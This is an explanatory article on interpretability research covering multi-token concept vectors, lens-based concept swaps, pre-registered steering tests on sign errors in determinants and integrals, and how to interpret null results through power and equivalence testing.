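Some concepts have no single token. A model asked to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light has to identify the object as a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The J-lens has one direction for "black" and another for "hole", but none for "black hole". Averaging the two directions doesn't help, because "hole black" would have the same average.

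Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, let the model build the direction itself. Their method, Concept Lens, asks the model to remember a concept and then shows it an unrelated fact, always "The capital of France is Paris." The text of that fact is the same for every concept, so any difference in the model's activity there must come from the concept. The concept's vector is a weighted average over those later positions:

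$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t)$$

In this formula, $h_t$ is the activity at position $t$ while the model remembers concept $C$, $\mu_t$ is the usual activity at that position, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. To use the vector at another layer, the researchers look for a vector there with nearly the same effect on the output, as estimated with the J-lens.

They checked the method on words that have their own token. For example, they split "airport" into "air" and "port", derived a vector from the two pieces, and compared it with the J-lens directions of 500 words. The right word was the closest match 98.0–99.8% of the time in the five models they tested. When they averaged the directions of the pieces instead, the right word was the closest match at most 66.8% of the time.

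For the causal test, Gong and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of sentences that involve the same relation but different unspoken concepts. They changed each concept into its partner, which gave 2,400 trials per model. Full replacement removed the old concept's direction and added the new one, and two other versions did only half of this. The ranges below cover the five models, using vectors based on the J-lens:

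| Edit | New answer in the top ten | Old answer still in the top ten | New answer in, old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 27.6–60.2% | 3.8–31.8% | 15.7–59.0% |
| Add the new concept only | 20.1–58.0% | 8.3–48.7% | 6.8–54.9% |
| Delete the old concept only | 3.9–5.4% | 30.0–43.2% | 1.0–1.7% |
| Add a random direction | 1.7–4.8% | 89.6–97.4% | 0.8–1.6% |

The new answer came mostly from adding the new concept. Deleting the old concept did little to produce it, as expected, but pushed the old answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials. These models therefore seem to have depended on the deleted direction more than Qwen3-VL-8B depended on its country directions. The comparison is loose because the random edit only added a direction, so it does not show how much damage deleting an unrelated component would do.

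These rates are also not comparable with the 70% for two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, because reaching the top ten is easier than becoming the top answer. A vector for "black hole" may still contain some information about "event horizon", since the model could activate one concept while retrieving the other.

Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rates of the five models under full replacement, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest. Nanda's weak results on the same Qwen model may therefore be partly due to the model, and not only to easy questions. Gong and colleagues also tried the template lens on these sentences, and it changed the answer cleanly in at most 9.8% of trials. In Claude, template swaps had worked about equally well for words of any length, so success with one model and one set of concepts doesn't reliably predict success with another.

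### What one word's direction leaves out

A lens swap that changes the name of a concept but not an answer that depends on it does not prove that the two tasks use separate representations. For the Canadian flag, exchanging "Canada" and "Australia" in Qwen3-VL-8B changed the country the model named but left the capital at "Ottawa". Swapping a set of 25 directions per country changed the capital to "Canberra". The narrower edit had apparently missed a part of the concept that the model uses to answer the capital question.

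Zahedi and colleagues found a clearer case of the problem in text. In Gemma-3-4B-it, J-lens swaps at a word's own token worked for 73% of questions about a country's capital and 45% of questions about which company makes a product, but almost never for antonyms or English-to-French translation. Yet copying the whole vector from another word's prompt changed the antonym 80% of the time and the translation 88% of the time. The vector therefore contained the information needed for these tasks, but the word's J-lens direction did not capture it.

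The researchers suggest that averaging is the cause. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, so averaging preserves it. "Flat" has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, and its effect depends on which sense is meant in context. Words with more senses did tend to rank lower in the J-lens readout at their own token.

Even for a single word, the J-lens may not give the best direction. The R-lens computes the Jacobian differently, treating certain nonlinear steps as constant so that fewer errors build up on the way back to early layers. *R-Lens* reports that, on 30 two-step questions, removing the bridge concept's R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing its J-lens direction in nearly all the models tested. Wang and Reid likewise report an ablation in which removing a single direction had no effect but removing ten did.

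Gong and colleagues improved on the word's direction but still used a single vector for each concept. The image study kept the J-lens directions and added more of them. Both approaches recovered effects that a swap between two words can miss, so some of the earlier failures are weaker evidence against sharing. Successes are also harder to interpret, because a direction drawn from all of the model's activity while it processes the concept of France, or a set broad enough to include "maple" for Canada, is more likely to encode facts about the country as well as the country itself.

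## Two tests with predictions fixed in advance

A researcher who can keep adding directions to a failed edit will often find a set that works. Readers can't judge the result unless they know how many other sets failed. Pre-registration addresses this by having researchers make a dated record of their predictions, methods and thresholds for success before they see the data.

Before a test that edits a concept, the record should specify the layers, the strength of the edit, the questions and the pass mark, because earlier results depended heavily on such choices. Llama detected injected thoughts more often at some layers than at others, and swaps on Claude worked more or less often depending on their strength and the kind of concept.

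Suppose an edit that does nothing useful has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a researcher tries it on five ranges of layers at three strengths. If the fifteen attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Fixing one combination in advance keeps it at 5%.

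### Bridge swaps in five small models

In July 2026, an independent researcher published a pre-registered test of the J-lens on an online forum. Anthropic had studied large models and did not know whether smaller ones would give the same results. The test covered five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Two were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three came from Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family. One of the Qwen3 models was a base model, with no training beyond pretraining.

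The author fitted a lens to each model on the same 100 Wikipedia texts, using Anthropic's published code unchanged. The plan set thresholds for four tests:

- whether the lens shows the model's coming answer in the middle layers before the model gives it
- whether the lens shows the bridge concept of a two-step question in those layers
- whether swapping the bridge concept changes the answer to match
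- how much of the variation in the model's activity lies along the lens's strongest directions, compared with chance

The two-step tests started from 90 questions and used only those the model answered correctly.

| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 7/90 | 15/90 | 8/90 | 28/90 | 37/90 |
| Bridge concept readable | 5/7 | 8/15 | 7/8 | 14/28 | 26/37 |
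| Swap puts the new answer first | 0/7 | 0/15 | 3/8 | 11/28 | 18/37 |
| Swap puts the new answer in the top five | 0/7 | 0/15 | 6/8 | 20/28 | 27/37 |
| Variation along lens directions, relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Valid answers in the report test | 5/14 | 12/14 | 10/14 | 13/14 | 14/14 |
| Valid answers readable beforehand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No swap worked in GPT-2, while 32 of 73 worked in the Qwen3 models. Counting any place in the top five as a pass would have raised the Qwen3 total to 53, so the pass mark should be set before the results are known.

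The base model had the highest success rate, so swaps can work without instruction training. The author also concludes that the difference comes from modern pretraining rather than size. The evidence does suggest that success doesn't depend on skill at the questions. GPT-2 355M answered about twice as many questions as the smaller GPT-2 but had no successful swaps, while Qwen3 0.6B answered only eight and had three successful swaps.

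Size is harder to rule out, because both GPT-2 models are smaller than all three Qwen3 models. A threshold somewhere between 355 million and 600 million parameters would explain the results equally well. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would be a better comparison for Qwen3 1.7B. Even then, the two families differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, as the author acknowledges, so the test could not show which of these matters.

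The author wrote the study's plan before most, but not all, of the data existed, so early results could have influenced some choices. The counts are small, and one more success would have raised Qwen3 0.6B from 38% to 50%. There was no question that all five models answered correctly, so their success rates come from partly different questions. The study also lacks the answer-swap control that Nanda's team used, so some of the Qwen3 successes could come from pushing the model directly toward the answer.

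The author logged departures from the plan, which is useful because a plan can't anticipate every problem. For example, Qwen can begin the word "Strawberry" with the token "S", and end-of-turn markers leaked into the text, so simple matching marked correct answers as wrong. The author fixed this by grading the first whole word.

### A lens that fits GPT-2 poorly

The author treats GPT-2 as a negative control, a case where the effect is absent and the method correctly finds nothing. The author supports this with two measures that agree. The swaps fail, and GPT-2's activity varies no more along the lens's strongest directions than expected by chance.

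However, both measures depend on the J-lens. If it describes GPT-2 badly, its directions may capture little of the model's activity, and a swap along them will change little. In that case, both measures would come out as they did even if GPT-2 used the bridge concept to find its answer.

In September 2026 another independent researcher found signs that the J-lens does fit GPT-2 poorly. Using 60 new prompts, the researcher compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token GPT-2 was about to output. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the 124M model and at 22 of 23 in the 355M model, and the two were practically tied at the remaining layer. In the early layers of the smaller model, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens's typical rank was never worse than 43.

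A programming error is unlikely to explain this result. When the researcher replaced the average Jacobian with the identity matrix, the output matched the logit lens exactly, as it should. The derivatives also closely matched a separate numerical check. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not change the outcome.

The number of tokens skipped at the start of each text when fitting the lens made a much larger difference. Skipping 32 tokens instead of none improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the J-lens still lost at every layer.

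The researcher also found that a lens can score well without showing anything about a prompt. When they kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the average Jacobian, the J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, which would have passed a test based only on rank. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, all common filler such as commas and spaces. The numbers they kept mostly belonged to a few dimensions in which GPT-2's activity is always unusually large.

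A lens that predicts the next token poorly may still be useful for finding concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the contents of J-space as words that are neither repeated from the input nor predicted as the next token. Even in Claude, the J-lens mostly predicted the next token worse than the older lenses did.

Wang and Reid gave Qwen 3.6 27B the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. When they applied the lens 39 layers before its target layer, its top token matched the model's final choice only 2% of the time, but they could still recover "Italy" from the activity. They explain that over such a distance, averaging cancels most effects, but the few directions that remain can still carry a concept.

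Wang and Reid therefore require a lens to rank the expected concept well above chance, and an edit along that concept's direction to have an effect, rather than judging the lens by its agreement with the output. GPT-2's results are mixed. The lens showed the bridge concept in 13 of the 22 questions, but no swap worked. The forum post doesn't report how often the lens would have shown an unrelated concept under the same threshold, so it is hard to tell how far above chance 13 is.

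The September experiment also tested the lenses on later tokens, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. At layer 9 of the 124M model, the J-lens gave tokens one to five places ahead lower probabilities than the logit lens did, by 8 to 9 units of natural logarithm, or a factor of several thousand. The gap was smaller in the 355M model, at 5.0 for the nearest token and about 7.3 for the furthest, although the researcher concludes that the J-lens's disadvantage grows with model size. The difference between near and distant tokens did grow in the larger model.

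The logit lens is also a strong competitor on GPT-2 in particular, where the tuned lens paper had already noted that it works reasonably well. On Gemma 3 4B, however, the J-lens revealed a bridge concept earlier than the logit lens did. The GPT-2 comparison is therefore a reason to doubt the zero swaps in GPT-2, but not the swaps that worked in other models.

Lens quality may still not be the whole explanation. The lens showed the bridge concept about as often in GPT-2 355M (8 of 15 questions) as in Qwen3 1.7B (14 of 28), but swaps succeeded on none of the 15 questions in GPT-2 and 11 of the 28 in Qwen3. However, even within Qwen3, whether the lens showed the concept was a poor guide to whether a swap would work. Swaps put the new answer in the top five for 20 questions, and in at least six of those the lens had not shown the bridge concept.

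GPT-2 may contain the bridge concept without using it, or it may use a part of the concept that the J-lens direction misses. Copying the whole vector from another question, as Zahedi and colleagues did when their swaps failed, would help distinguish these explanations. Twenty-two trials would also miss a rare effect.

### What the report test measured

The July author also concludes that none of the five models can report what is in its own workspace, even when a swap shows that the model uses it. The evidence is the low number of readable reports in the last row of the table. But that test measured whether the lens could show an answer before the model gave it, not whether a model could report a concept it was using.

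The models gave valid answers to 54 of the 70 report prompts, and in 52 of those cases the lens had not shown the answer in the middle layers. The author's conclusion would require the reverse, a concept that the lens shows, or that a swap shows to be useful, but that the model cannot name. The models were never asked to name the bridge concept of a two-step question.

The result may only mean that small models choose such answers in later layers. The lens also matched Claude's upcoming answers best in the later layers, whereas the July study tested for them in the middle third of each model.

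A better test would use one swap for both kinds of question. If exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer about the number of legs, researchers should apply the same edit when the model has to name the animal that spins webs. If both answers change, that would suggest that naming and counting use the same direction. If only the number changes, that would support the idea that the model uses a concept in a form that it can't report.

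### One wrong sign in a long calculation

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used pre-registration on a larger scale. They studied a mistake in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, and then does the rest of the calculation correctly.

One of their two tasks was to find the determinant of a 4 × 4 table of numbers, a single value that a model can calculate from four smaller determinants. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote one calculation as

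$$-3\det(A_{11}) - (-4)\det(A_{12}) - (-4)\det(A_{13}) - (-3)\det(A_{14})$$

The sign before the third term should have been a plus. The smaller determinant in that term was 30, so the term should have contributed −120, but it contributed +120. The model therefore answered 323 instead of 83.

The other task was integration by parts, a calculus method based on the rule

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

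Using the rule repeatedly puts one subtraction inside another. For example, $-2(xe^x - e^x)$ should become $-2xe^x + 2e^x$, but a model may write $-2xe^x - 2e^x$.

Five open models attempted a total of 11,675 determinants and 6,470 integrals. The researchers kept the solutions in which the first mistake was only a wrong sign, along with correct solutions for comparison. They then gave each model its own solution up to the token just before the sign and measured the lead, which is the score of the sign it had written minus the score of the other sign. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and reserved another 2,253 for the main test.

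To change the sign, they took the direction that the model's output weights assign to "−" and subtracted the one for "+":

$$d = W_U[-] - W_U[+]$$

After adjusting $d$ for the model's final rescaling step and giving it a length of one, they edited the output $m$ of the MLPs in two late layers:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \alpha\,(m \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this edit removes the direction from the MLP's output. The main results use $\alpha = 3$, which reverses the MLP's contribution and doubles it. If the MLP contributed 2 units towards minus, the edit makes it contribute 4 towards plus.

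The researchers call this "minus-removal", but the formula also reverses a contribution towards plus, which may explain why the edit affected two of the models differently. In Llama 3.3 70B, one of the layers strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write, and the edit flipped 29 of 68 wrong plus signs to minus. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the edited layers push towards minus even when the model writes a plus on a determinant. Reversing that push made a plus more likely, and none of 104 wrong plus signs flipped.

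### The plans and the scorecard

The researchers wrote a plan for each model and saved it in a version-control system, which records when each file changes, between 31 August and 15 September 2026. Each saved version also contained the new test cases and the chosen layers. They did this before measuring anything on that model's new cases. Every plan had six predictions with numerical pass marks:

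| Prediction | Models in which it held |
|---|---|
| The push towards the wrong sign peaks late in the network | 3 of 5 |
| The chosen layers push towards the sign the model writes | 4 of 5 |
| The sign direction separates cases with a minus from cases with a plus | 3 of 5 |
| Removing the sign signal weakens the wrong sign | 4 of 5 |
| The signal affects correct answers in the way the plan describes | 4 of 4 |
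| Steering flips wrong signs, while a control direction does not | 5 of 5 |

The predictions held in 23 of 29 cases. The plan for Gemma 3 27B originally had a pass mark for correct answers, but the researchers withdrew it before taking any measurements. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the researchers predicted in the plan that removal and steering would have almost no effect, so those predictions held because the edits failed.

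The total combines quite different tests. In Mistral Small 24B, steering was predicted to break at least 40% of correct answers, and it broke 74%. In Llama, activity copied from errors was predicted to weaken the correct sign but break no more than 5% of correct answers, and it broke none. The Phi-4 test used errors instead of correct answers.

Scoring rules also differed between models. Phi-4 fell just short of its pass mark for late peaks in integration by parts, but the researchers had planned to judge its two tasks together, so they counted the prediction as met. Mistral missed a pass mark on the same task, and they scored that as a near miss. They label Llama's steering prediction exploratory because they added it after saving the plan. Counting Phi-4's shortfall as a miss and leaving out Llama's exploratory prediction would give 21 of 28 predictions met.

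The scorecard also covers determinants more fully than integration by parts. A separate plan for Llama on integration by parts met 11 of its 12 pass marks. The steering results on the new cases, at triple strength, allow a comparison of both tasks:

| Model | Predictions met | Wrong minus signs flipped, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 of 5 | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
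| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 6 | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 of 6 | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 of 6 | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

The highest rate, 93% for Llama on integration by parts, comes from only 14 cases. The direction matters, because a random direction of the same size flipped just one of 923 wrong minus signs across both sets of cases. But the edit affects correct minus signs as well as wrong ones. In Llama's new determinant cases, it broke 74 of the 76 correct minus signs and none of the 54 correct plus signs.

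The plans' contribution is clearest for Gemma. The prediction was that at least half of all errors would peak at layer 55 of 62 or later, but only 43% did for determinants and 40% for integration by parts. Elsewhere the paper reports that 72% and 70% of Gemma's errors peak late, and without the plan readers would have seen only these higher figures. They count peaks anywhere in the last quarter of the network, include the cases used to choose the layers, and leave out cases where the written sign had only a weak lead.

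According to the scorecard, the plan fixed layers 55 and 58 for Gemma, and the new cases later pointed to 58 and 60. The steering section, however, describes 58 and 60 as the layers fixed in advance. Gemma's steering results may therefore depend on a choice the researchers made after seeing the test data.

The five plans are not independent tests of one theory either, because the researchers ran the models in sequence and used what they learned from the earlier ones to set the later pass marks. This is a sensible way to work, but it makes a high total less surprising.

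### The model that barely responded

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether locating the layers where a model writes the sign would also show where they could change it. Phi-4 is their main counterexample. Its errors peaked in the last quarter of the network in 97% of determinant cases and all integration cases, the highest combined figures of the five models, yet steering flipped only about 4% of its wrong minus signs on each task.

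Fixing the prediction in advance shows that the researchers did not invent it to explain the new results, but it probably did not come from theory. In the cases they used to choose the layers, the same edit flipped 1 of 51 wrong minus signs in determinants and 1 of 40 in integration by parts. If they ran those cases first, the new cases mainly show that the failure repeats.

Exploratory tests outside the plan suggest two reasons for it. The first is that Phi-4 gives the wrong sign a much higher probability than the right one. On determinant errors, the wrong sign's median lead was 17.8, which makes it about 54 million times as likely. Steering typically reduced the lead to 58% of its original size. For the median case, that would leave a lead of about 10.3, and the wrong sign would still be about 30,000 times as likely.

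The second reason is that many layers contribute to the sign. When the researchers took the fifteen MLPs that contributed most on determinants and replaced each one's output with its average, the lead fell by only 1.34.

At $\alpha = 12$, much stronger than planned, an edit to one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and an edit to another flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. A random direction still had almost no effect. The sign direction therefore influences Phi-4's output, but the planned strength was too low to change it in most cases. On integration by parts, the average push at $\alpha = 12$ was larger than any lead in the set, so this result shows that the edit can override the model's original answer, not that it corrects the computation.

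### One direction, but no test of transfer

The same edit flipped signs in determinants and in integration by parts, but the experiment doesn't test whether the two tasks share a representation of "negative". Agarwal and colleagues calculated the sign direction from each model's output weights rather than learning it from either task. The paper refers once to "per-task directions", but its method produces a single direction for each model.

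That direction separates the scores of the two sign tokens, so reversing a late layer's contribution along it should make the other sign more likely in any task where the model outputs one of them. The edit could therefore work in both algebra and calculus even if the models represent negative terms quite differently in the two.

To test for sharing, the researchers could learn a direction from determinants alone, by comparing the model's activity before it writes a sign when the correct sign is minus and when it is plus. They could then add this direction to the model's activity while it solves an integral, with the layers, strength and pass mark fixed in advance. Learning the direction from integrals and trying it on determinants would test transfer the other way. Shan's experiment on "previous" and "next" came closer to this design because it took a difference in activity found with numbers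 and applied it to letters.

Even successful transfer would show only that both tasks use the direction to choose a sign. A downstream test would have to check whether the model also uses the new sign in the rest of its calculation. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue after the edit, and a few cases agreed with the main results. They could not score these continuations at scale because the solutions were long and, when the edit was strong, often ended without a readable final answer.

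## What a null result rules out

A test gives a null result when it detects no effect. For example, no swap worked in GPT-2, none of the 48 swaps of number words worked in Claude, and no trial on Llama 3.1 405B met the strict standard for reporting an injected thought. An edit can fail for reasons unrelated to whether tasks share a concept, so results like these don't rule out sharing.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing models' explanations of themselves, proposes that a positive result should count only if it passes a control for specificity. A negative result should support only the verdict "not established", and only for the intervention, location, measure and strength that the researchers tried, because the concept may affect the answer by a route they didn't test. Under a strict reading of this rule, no null result could count against sharing. A null result can count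 for more if the researchers show that their test would probably have found a shared representation had one existed.

### Five conditions

| What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Before any edit, keep only questions that the model answers correctly for both the old concept and the new one |
| The direction fits the concept | Show that it changes some other answer it ought to change, on questions not used to find it |
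| The edit covers every position and layer that matters | Copy whole vectors over wider and wider sets of positions and layers until the answer changes |
| The edit is strong enough without damaging the model | Raise the strength in steps and track unrelated questions as well |
| No intact copy of the old concept compensates | Train a new probe on the edited activity, then edit whatever it finds |

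It is easy to run the first check on the original concept and forget the replacement. If a model doesn't know the capital of Jamaica, replacing Denmark with Jamaica can't produce "Kingston", even if the model knows the capital of Denmark.

The method used to fit a direction can greatly change the measured effect of an edit. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares three ways of finding directions for something's category, such as the country that contains Paris. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits with the paper's own directions scored 0.56 for causal effect, compared with 0.35 for directions from a standard classifier and 0.16 for directions from simple averages. A researcher who had only the averages might have concluded that the model hardly uses these categories.

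Whether a concept can be read from a direction is a poor test of how well the direction fits that concept. Nadaf found function vectors that made models do a task with over 90% accuracy, even though the logit lens decoded them into incoherent words. A tuned lens made only one of 14 such cases readable. A more flexible probe recovered five of the ten cases tried, and no decoder could read the other five.

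An edit can also be too weak or too strong. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) addresses the possibility of a weak edit by testing a range of strengths and finding that the effect stayed flat. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, where visitors can try swaps on open models, swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work better over fewer layers.

Researchers should also confirm that the edit took place. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a bug in which two pieces of code attached to the same layer interfere and can silently produce invalid numbers. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) warns that some software reads one vector for a layer but edits a different one. Comparing the activity before and after the edit would catch both problems.

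### Zero transfer at all 28 layers

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a null result that disappeared when they edited more positions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new word. A probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy.

They averaged the activity at that token over prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts for another. A trial counted as a transfer if the model then did the first task. The transfer rate was 0% at all 28 layers. It was also 0% when they replaced the activity at the first token of the new question instead.

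Replacing the activity at many positions together changed the result. For one pair of tasks, capitalising and repeating, replacing every token of the example answers at layer 8 gave 94% transfer, and replacing every token of the examples gave 96% (95% confidence interval 87–99%, 50 trials). Replacing one to three positions had no effect, and replacing ten gave only 10%. By layer 16, even replacing every token had almost no effect.

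Another test explains the zero results. When the researchers set the vector at the last example token to zero at layer 14, or replaced it with random numbers, the model still did the original task with 100% accuracy. The other examples contained enough information to identify the task, so changing one position could not override them.

The 96% comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Over all 56 ordered pairs, the average was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Also, replacing the activity at every example token at a point less than a third of the way through the model is close to giving the model different examples. The experiment therefore shows that the narrow edit was inadequate, but it provides little evidence about the form of the task information.

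Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores templates for the output format rather than abstract tasks, based on the pairs that failed to transfer. For instance, transfer was 0% between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added. But their antonym task hardly transferred either, even though function vectors for antonyms work well in other models, so the low average may be partly because the method suits some tasks better than others.

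*Represented but misread* (2026) gives another example of how the choice of position matters. It swapped activations between the base version of OLMo 2 and a fine-tuned version to find out where a difference in their behaviour came from. Swapping them at the text the models were reading transferred none of the difference at any of 12 layers, but swapping them at the instruction before the text transferred roughly a third to a half of it at several lower layers.

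Patching one layer at a time has the same weakness. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports that this had an average effect of about zero at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B. According to the paper, this result could mean either that the processing is spread over many components or that it happens in one place the method missed. To tell these apart, the paper recommends patching several consecutive layers together and editing specific directions.

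### Copies that survive the edit

Jiang tested what remains after removing the direction that a probe relies on. The models had to track a property of their input, such as whether the digits read so far included an odd number of ones. After the removal, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case examined. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

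A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores the same value $y$ in two places, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Removing the first leaves

$$h' = (0, y)$$

and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If the model also reads the first place, its answers fail. If it reads the second, nothing happens. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$, because the edit never removed it.

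Jiang therefore removed one direction, trained a new probe, removed the direction it found, and continued until no linear probe did better than chance. Removing all of these directions reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In one of the models, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%. That direction captured no more of the model's activity than a random one did, so the tiny effect didn't show whether the model used the information. Repeated removal still can't rule out a copy of the information that only a nonlinear probe could find.

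Models can also repair some damage while running. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many single attention heads. This could hide much of an effect, though often not all of it.

A null result is ambiguous if the original concept can still be decoded after the edit. Suppose a swap from France to China changes the model's answer for the country but not for the capital, and "France" can still be decoded from the edited activity with a new probe. The remaining information may be a backup of a shared representation, or it may be a separate representation that the capital task already used. To find out which, the researcher can swap only the direction that the new probe uses. If the country, the capital and the language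 all change, the model stores a shared concept more than once. If only the capital changes, the capital task has its own representation. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use.

### What zero successes can exclude

A test with no successes still allows for a low success rate. If each of $n$ independent trials succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

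$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Result | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 7 (swaps in the smaller GPT-2) | 35% |
| 0 of 22 (swaps in both GPT-2 models) | 12.7% |
| 0 of 400 (injections in Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.75% |

The GPT-2 test in the forum post *small models have a global workspace* produced 22 failures and no successes. That is enough to rule out a success rate like the 44% of the Qwen3 models, but not a rate of 10%. At 10%, all 22 attempts would still fail about one time in ten.

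These bounds assume that the trials are independent and that new trials would resemble the old ones. The 400 injections used only two concepts, so they are weak evidence of how Llama would do with others. The bounds also apply to the success rate of a particular edit, so a bound of 0.75% does not mean there is a 0.75% chance of a shared representation.

The same calculation applies when the zeros are in the control condition. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false positives in 50 trials on Llama and 30 on Qwen, so the upper bounds on the false-positive rates are 5.8% and 9.5%. At each model's worst layer, only 4.3% and 3.6% of responses reported an injection. Because these rates are below the bounds, the controls alone can't show that the models detected anything at those layers, though they easily can for the best layers.

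### Why power matters

The power of a test is the probability that it finds an effect that exists. Let $q$ be the probability of sharing before the test and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sharing} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{q\,(1-\text{power})}{q\,(1-\text{power}) + (1-q)(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose that sharing is as likely as not to begin with, and that the false-positive rate is 5%. With 80% power, the result is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. Other levels of power give very different answers:

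| Power | Probability of sharing after a null result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 49% |

At 30% power, the null result hardly changes the original 50%.

More trials don't necessarily help. If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, then all five hold with a probability of only

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

When one of them fails, the edit may have no effect in any trial, so a thousand trials would all give the same misleading result. The power of such a test would stay at little more than a third.

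Researchers can estimate a test's power with a positive control, a case with a known effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one to check an ablation test on Pythia, a family of small open models. For each concept, the researchers removed a direction that should affect the prediction of that concept's word. The test detected the effect every time at layer 8 of the 160-million-parameter model and 79% of the time at layer 4, but only 7% of the time at layer 8 of the 410-million-parameter model.

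In that last setting, removing the direction usually harmed predictions of the concept's word less than it harmed other predictions. The control had therefore failed to create the effect the test was supposed to find, so the 7% doesn't measure power either. The researchers relied on the control only in the smaller model, where this didn't happen. They acknowledge that choosing the settings by the same score affects their reported detection rates.

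The effect in a positive control should also be about as hard to detect as the effect being tested. A swap that changes "France" to "China" when the model names the country shows that the edit can work, but the test could still miss a weaker effect when the model names the capital.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An ordinary statistical test may find no significant difference just because there is too little data. Equivalence testing checks whether the data can exclude every effect large enough to matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a range of effects too small to matter. One test checks whether the data exclude effects above that range, and the other checks whether they exclude effects below it. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher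 can call the effect practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range.

Suppose a France-to-China swap produces the new capital in 12% of trials, and a random edit of the same size does so in 10%. The researcher has decided that differences under ten percentage points are too small to matter.

| Trials of each kind | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
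|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8.3 to 12.3 points | Inconclusive |
| 200 | −3.1 to 7.1 points | Practically equivalent |

The two edits differ by two points in both experiments, and neither difference is statistically significant. Only the larger experiment gives evidence that the swap has no useful effect.

What a null result rules out depends on the equivalence range, which is why Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to set it in advance. Tomek and colleagues give an example that would suit a test of sharing. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and one explanation is that the muscle has become more acidic. Based on earlier work, acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to have this effect. If the measured change lies within 0.1 units of zero, acidity can't be the main cause. Researchers testing for sharing could similarly work out how often the capital should change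 if it depends on the same direction as the country's name, and set the limit well below that. Only the upper limit matters here, because sharing predicts more new capitals, not fewer.

*Lagged Coupling* similarly reports its null results relative to the smallest effect it could detect in each model. This threshold rises from 0.004 in the smallest model (160 million parameters) to 0.033 in the largest (12 billion). The effect that a null result could miss is therefore about eight times as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

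### A null result that depends on its yardstick

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) reports a null result on a much larger scale. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, and compared the vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features at a time. In its simplest form, it turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths

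$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a fixed offset. Each feature also has a direction, and adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths approximately restores $h$. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

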